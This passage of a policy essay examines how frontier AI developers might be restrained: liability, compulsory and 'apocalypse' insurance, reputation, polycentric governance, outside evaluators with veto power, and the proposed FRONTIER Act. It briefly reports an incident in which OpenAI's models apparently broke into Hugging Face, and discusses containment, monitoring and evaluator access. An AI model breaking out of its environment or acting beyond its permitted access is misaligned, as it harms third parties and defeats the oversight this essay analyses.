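Anthropic once promised to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models, dropped that promise. Calvin's complaints include this change and a weaker set of rules that contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company.

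Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises industry standards by showing that a leading company can be careful. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. The strategy has probably had some effect, but it makes safety depend on staying competitive. A company that must remain at the frontier to do any good will find it hard to stop development, and it can rewrite a voluntary promise just when keeping that promise would hurt its business.

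Both companies have in effect acknowledged the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei has written about pacing frontier AI development. Officials, in turn, may be waiting for the companies to act. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes policymakers who think the companies have AI under control and people in the industry who expect regulation to fix the problem.

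### Making developers pay

Economists usually deal with this kind of problem by making whoever creates a risk bear its cost. Liability does this after an accident. It suits limited harms such as the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI could pay for the damage. It works less well if a criminal uses a model in an attack, because the victims may have to prove which model helped and that its developer was at fault. And if the harm exceeds the developer's assets, the developer can't pay for all of it, which is the judgment-proof problem again.

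As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose 200 small accidents happen for every one that causes $2 trillion in harm. Charging $10 billion for each small accident would cover the large one, and the developer would pay while it still had the money. But judges would have to estimate that ratio, and nobody has good data on it.

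#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance puts a price on the risk in advance. Suppose 100 companies each have $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage. None could pay for its own accident, but if each paid a premium of $1 billion a year, together they could cover the one accident expected per year. Safer companies would pay less. In the earlier example, full insurance would cost the developer $20 billion, twice what it would gain from early release, so it would choose to wait.

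Frontier AI is hard to insure. Only a few companies build such models, and several might fail at once if they used the same flawed training method. Insurers also have little experience on which to base premiums. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, had less than $1 trillion in capital in 2025, so even together they could not cover a $2 trillion accident.

Nuclear power is an example of how governments handle such cases. US law requires the owners of nuclear plants to buy insurance and to share the cost of an accident that exceeds it. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the owners' liability beyond that amount. Victims can get compensation quickly, but the public bears the risk of damage above the limit.

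#### Apocalypse insurance

No insurer can pay for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer would therefore have a reason to sell such a policy cheaply, and the premium would not discourage the developer from taking the risk.

Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed "apocalypse insurance" to get round this. Developers would have to pay everyone they endangered before taking the risk. He derives this from the libertarian principle that people may do as they like with their own lives and property, but commit a kind of theft if they gamble with other people's lives, keep the winnings and leave those people with the losses.

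The principle can be very restrictive. Suppose people would accept $10,000 each, on average, for a 1 percent chance of death. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of the world's annual output. At the same rate, a risk of one in 10,000 would cost $800 billion, not far below Anthropic's valuation in May. Some people would refuse at any price, so a libertarian who insisted on everyone's consent would have to forbid the project.

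The bill depends on the estimate of the risk. At one chance in a billion, it would be only $8 million, which any large developer could pay. Soares suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to help estimate the risk. But someone who bet correctly on extinction could not collect the winnings, so the market has the same defect as ordinary insurance. Developers could pay partly in shares of the wealth their AI might create, though people who expected to die would not value the shares highly.

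Soares does not expect anyone to adopt the scheme and calls for states to enforce a worldwide shutdown as a last resort. Libertarians can reject that conclusion if they think the risk is much lower, but a developer's freedom is not enough reason to reject it, because the people at risk have rights too.

#### Reputation

A developer with a bad safety record may lose customers, investors and staff. These losses can come faster than a lawsuit, and a company that isn't sure how the public would react to a disaster may be more cautious than the law requires. But people can punish a developer only for what they know about. OpenAI took about a week to learn what its models had done to Hugging Face, and Anthropic needed a second search to find its fourth incident. A good reputation also matters less to a company that expects to win an overwhelming lead soon, since it may not need anyone's goodwill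 afterwards.

### Alternatives to the state, or uses of it?

Reputation is the restraint that depends least on government. Journalists, evaluators and employees can expose a company without official permission. Even so, fraud laws give companies a reason to tell investors the truth, and whistleblower protections make it safer for employees to speak. State attorneys general can also issue subpoenas, legal demands for evidence that journalists and competitors cannot issue. After the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios.

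Liability and compulsory insurance depend on the state much more. A court has to decide who caused the harm and be able to seize the assets of a company that won't pay. Private arbitration can settle a dispute between two companies whose contract provides for it, but bystanders have no contract with a developer. Soares would prefer a voluntary system in which everyone refused to trade with uninsured developers. Chipmakers and data centre owners could in principle boycott uninsured developers of frontier AI, but each would profit by breaking the boycott.

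These remedies therefore depend on the state, though they give it much less power than a monopoly would. A judge who awards damages does not own the model or decide who may use it, and an insurer can decide which precautions deserve a lower premium. But their reach is limited. An American court can do little to a foreign developer with no American assets. A small group that publishes a dangerous model's weights may have nothing worth seizing, and other people will have copies by the time anyone sues. To deter such a group, a government would have to require proof of insurance before publication and be able to stop anyone from publishing without it.

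## Can power be divided between governments and private defenders?

Courts, insurers and journalists can each restrain an AI company without running it. Some writers want to build a whole system of control from such checks. They reject a state monopoly but doubt that private defenders can manage without the state, so they have to decide who does each task and who has the authority to stop whom.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier fear both a state that nobody can restrain and a state too weak to protect anyone. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who call these the "despotic Leviathan" and the "absent Leviathan" and argue that liberty lasts only in a "narrow corridor" between them, where the state and society are both strong enough to check each other.

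Bullock, Hammond and Krier think advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it for surveillance and control on a scale never possible before, or companies and other groups could become so capable with it that the state loses its authority over them. The changes might begin with small decisions. A benefits officer can make an exception for a family whose case the rules do not fit, but an automated system may apply the same rule to everyone, and one order from above can change that rule everywhere. Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend technical safeguards, public agencies that combine AI with real human oversight, and regulations that officials can revise quickly.

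They do not estimate which danger is closer. But their argument counts against simply keeping the state weak, because a government that does not understand AI cannot restrain the companies that build it.

### Many centres of decision

Polycentric governance is control by several partly independent centres, each with its own powers, that can check and learn from one another. The political economist Elinor Ostrom tested the idea by studying American police forces, work she described in her 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*. She found that the right size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, while crime laboratories worked better on a large scale.

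Ostrom is better known for studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people managed without private ownership or state control. Many of these arrangements failed. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* identifies three features of those that lasted: the people who used the resource governed it and bore the consequences, they noticed violations while doing their own work, and they had several overlapping ways to enforce the rules.

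Local control often also needed a higher authority. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations share out the water within each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between them. It has met every Thursday for at least five centuries.

The essay applies this to AI by leaving most decisions about its use to people who know the field. Cancer specialists can judge a diagnostic tool better than a central regulator can. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify a practice that relied on an unsafe tool, and an insurer could charge it more. But the essay gives states two tasks that professions cannot do alone: protecting the weights of frontier models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It also concedes that checks on use will not stop a few companies from controlling the strongest models.

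Ostrom's cases are an imperfect guide to catastrophic risk. Fishers who empty a lake lose their own living, whereas an AI developer's mistake could kill people who never used its product. Farmers can see a neighbour taking too much water, but nobody can see what someone does with a downloaded model. Late in her career, Ostrom argued that cities and countries should cut carbon emissions without waiting for a global treaty. That makes sense for emissions because every tonne avoided helps, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, one developer outside the agreement could kill everyone.

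Professions also have their own interests. A reader commenting on the essay warns that taxi drivers might call a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs.

### Who can stop a developer?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies polycentric governance to frontier AI companies. It separates the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. A developer currently has all three, while an outside evaluator can only check and warn.

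In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as an employee, and Altman committed OpenAI to do the same. Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor also has secure funding, a known procedure for moving from a question to an order, and the power to act, for example by freezing a product.

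They therefore propose a supervisor inside each company, paid from a common fund, who could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of ability, and the use of agents outside a sealed test environment. Companies could begin without an agreement by publishing who can stop a project, how long each model took to build, and how long outsiders took to check it. Contracts and then laws would follow.

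Governments, hospitals and banks could add pressure by refusing to buy from a company that would not say who can stop its models. Pension funds could ask for the same information before investing. This would have little effect on open-weight models, since no company controls the copies and there would be nowhere to place a supervisor. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

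#### The price of a veto

Giving more bodies a veto makes it less likely that a dangerous model gets through and more likely that a safe one is blocked. Suppose a company, an evaluator and a government agency each judge models independently, and each is wrong about 10 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If any of the three can block a release, 0.1 percent of dangerous models get through and about 27 percent of safe ones are blocked.

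| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model gets through | Chance that a safe model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can stop it | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two must agree to stop it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 27% | 0.1% |

A single veto is worth its drawbacks if the possible harm is catastrophic, but it would be a poor rule for ordinary software. The figures also assume that all three parties make their errors independently. If the evaluator always copied the company's judgement, a dangerous model would get past the single-veto rule 1 percent of the time, ten times as often as with independent judgements. If all three relied on the same faulty test, it would get through 10 percent of the time.

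### Third-party evaluation and the FRONTIER Act

The most developed American plan for outside evaluation is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Under the bill, a licensed evaluator would judge whether a company's safety measures were good enough, and an auditor would check each year whether the company followed its own published rules. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law.

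The table compares the bill's licensed evaluators with today's voluntary reviews and with the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

| | Voluntary reviews | FRONTIER Act | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the evaluator? | The developer | The Commerce Department | An independent body |
| Who pays? | Depends on the agreement | The developer, which hires the evaluator | A fund to which all participating developers contribute |
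| What access does the evaluator get? | Whatever the developer allows | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The same as an employee |
| Who can stop the model? | The developer | The developer or the Secretary of Commerce | The developer or the supervisor |

The value of a test depends largely on the tester's access to the model. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests counting an hour of testing in full only if the tester can examine the model's weights. An hour spent sending the model questions from outside would count as 0.2. With these placeholder values, 1,000 hours of outside questioning would count for no more than 200 hours with full access. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that even an evaluator who sees the important evidence may be unable to publish it. Under the bill, evaluators would have to report any important limit on their access, and officials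 could ask for the unredacted report.

#### From a warning to an order

At least every six months, a licensed evaluator would send a report to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The company would also have to publish a redacted version.

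An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90, but the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

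This would clearly divide the work between private experts, who would find the danger, and an official, who would use force. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, which would make it easier to challenge than the unexplained order against Fable 5.

#### What the bill leaves out

Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. That restriction is a serious flaw if training keeps requiring fewer operations. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold improvement each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁶ two years later and fall outside the definition.

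The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company's safety measures would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed this risk. A very profitable model might therefore pass even if it put people in substantial danger and they gained little from it.

The bill, which is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, would also stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports for frontier developers. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but the country would lose the chance to compare different rules, which Ostrom considered a major advantage of having many centres. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue.

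#### Where the bill stands

Congress has made little progress. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models, in response to the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not become law by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

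### Public testing or secret testing?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, already tests models for the government. It works with companies by agreement, and Mehta notes that it has no power to punish them or make them report incidents. In June, a House committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

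However, the Office of Sen. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) points out that under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when officials may share their assessments of a model with developers and researchers. The letter argues that open findings help later researchers.

Leicht expects intelligence agencies to argue that only they have the expertise to oversee AI. Capable outside evaluators would undermine that claim. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another private group, Redwood Research, were asked to examine what had gone wrong at OpenAI. If such groups can test models better than the NSA, officials will find it harder to justify moving the work to agencies that do it in secret. Agencies that lack staff could also rely on private evaluators.

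This is a good argument about testing, but secrecy has other justifications. An outside evaluator may know exactly what a model can do without knowing which terrorist group is trying to use it. Officials can also classify the information an evaluator needs, and then point out that the evaluator lacks it. Leicht therefore wants to keep civilian agencies involved and protect whistleblowers. Leicht also wants Congress to act before the next emergency, because laws written in a panic tend to give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

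Some work needs a central office. A jailbreak that works on one company's agent may also work on its competitors', and an evaluator attached to one company could easily miss this. Mehta proposes a government clearing house that would collect reports from every developer and pass them to specialist groups with prepared responses. The clearing house could also collect findings from competing private evaluators without replacing those evaluators.

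### The cryptography findings

Dividing these tasks is especially hard when a discovery is itself dangerous. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both attacks publicly because neither affected any system in use.

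The companies treated the weaknesses they disclosed in December much more cautiously. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December, though the statement does not rule out a private decision to slow down. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

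The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If a foreign laboratory found the same weakness, an American pause would only have delayed the people trying to replace the vulnerable systems.

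Those replacements take a long time. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data is unchanged. The US standards agency has told users to stop relying on it by the end of 2030. Publishing a complete attack immediately could therefore help criminals for years, but keeping the weakness from the people who write standards and software would delay the repair.

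The NSA should help decide what to publish, because it may know whether an enemy is already using a weakness. But it should not decide alone, because it breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. It may therefore want to keep a useful weakness secret, as it reportedly did with the flaw behind EternalBlue. It would be better to keep the working attack secret for a limited time, set a date for reviewing the secrecy, and tell independent cryptographers and standards bodies enough to begin replacing the affected systems. Research on replacements could continue throughout. Research that uses AI to look for new attacks is harder to justify, since it could produce another dangerous discovery.

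### Objections to mixed systems

#### Slow decisions

Dividing power takes time. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have to hire an evaluator within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence, so they might not need one until 18 months or more after the bill became law. A report every six months could also miss a model altogether. OpenAI, for example, shelved one version of Astra in September and released the next in November.

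The bill has faster procedures for emergencies, but its 72-hour deadline starts only when the evaluator recognises the danger, and OpenAI took more than a week to do so in the Hugging Face incident. Automatic limits could help. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to make that decision during a panic. A developer could likewise agree in advance that certain behaviour would stop a test.

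Even a supervisor with ample time may hesitate to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones.

#### Blurred responsibility

After a disaster, the developer could point to the evaluator's approval, the evaluator could blame incomplete records, and the Secretary of Commerce could say nobody had sent a warning. The bill would make accountability harder still by protecting licensed evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because few evaluators could afford to take the work if one mistake might bankrupt them. An evaluator that approved unsafe models could still lose its licence.

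Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important decision to have a named owner, with a record of any warning that person overruled. That would make it harder for individuals to avoid responsibility for a committee's decisions. But people who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rate down.

#### Captured evaluators

Under the bill, companies would choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator known for strictness might lose business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The bill would require evaluators to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry, and a government auditor would report on this every year. A safer system would have the regulator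 assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

The problem is career ties as well as money. Few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to. Making evaluators wait before they could join a company they had reviewed would help, but it would make them harder to recruit.

#### Government override

A government can override its partners in a crisis, as one did when it ordered Fable 5 offline. Such an order can also interrupt work the government depends on. In June, an official said the NSA's security testers had lost access to Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing, according to a post reported by Defense One (2026).

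Dividing power among several centres offers little protection if one emergency order can override them all. The FRONTIER Act would limit federal officials by making its emergency orders their only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could give another reason, such as espionage or export control, and a company might lose months of business before a court ruled.

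The bill also does much less to restrain the government's own use of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so if an agency used a frontier model for lawful mass surveillance, a licensed evaluator would have no duty to assess the danger.
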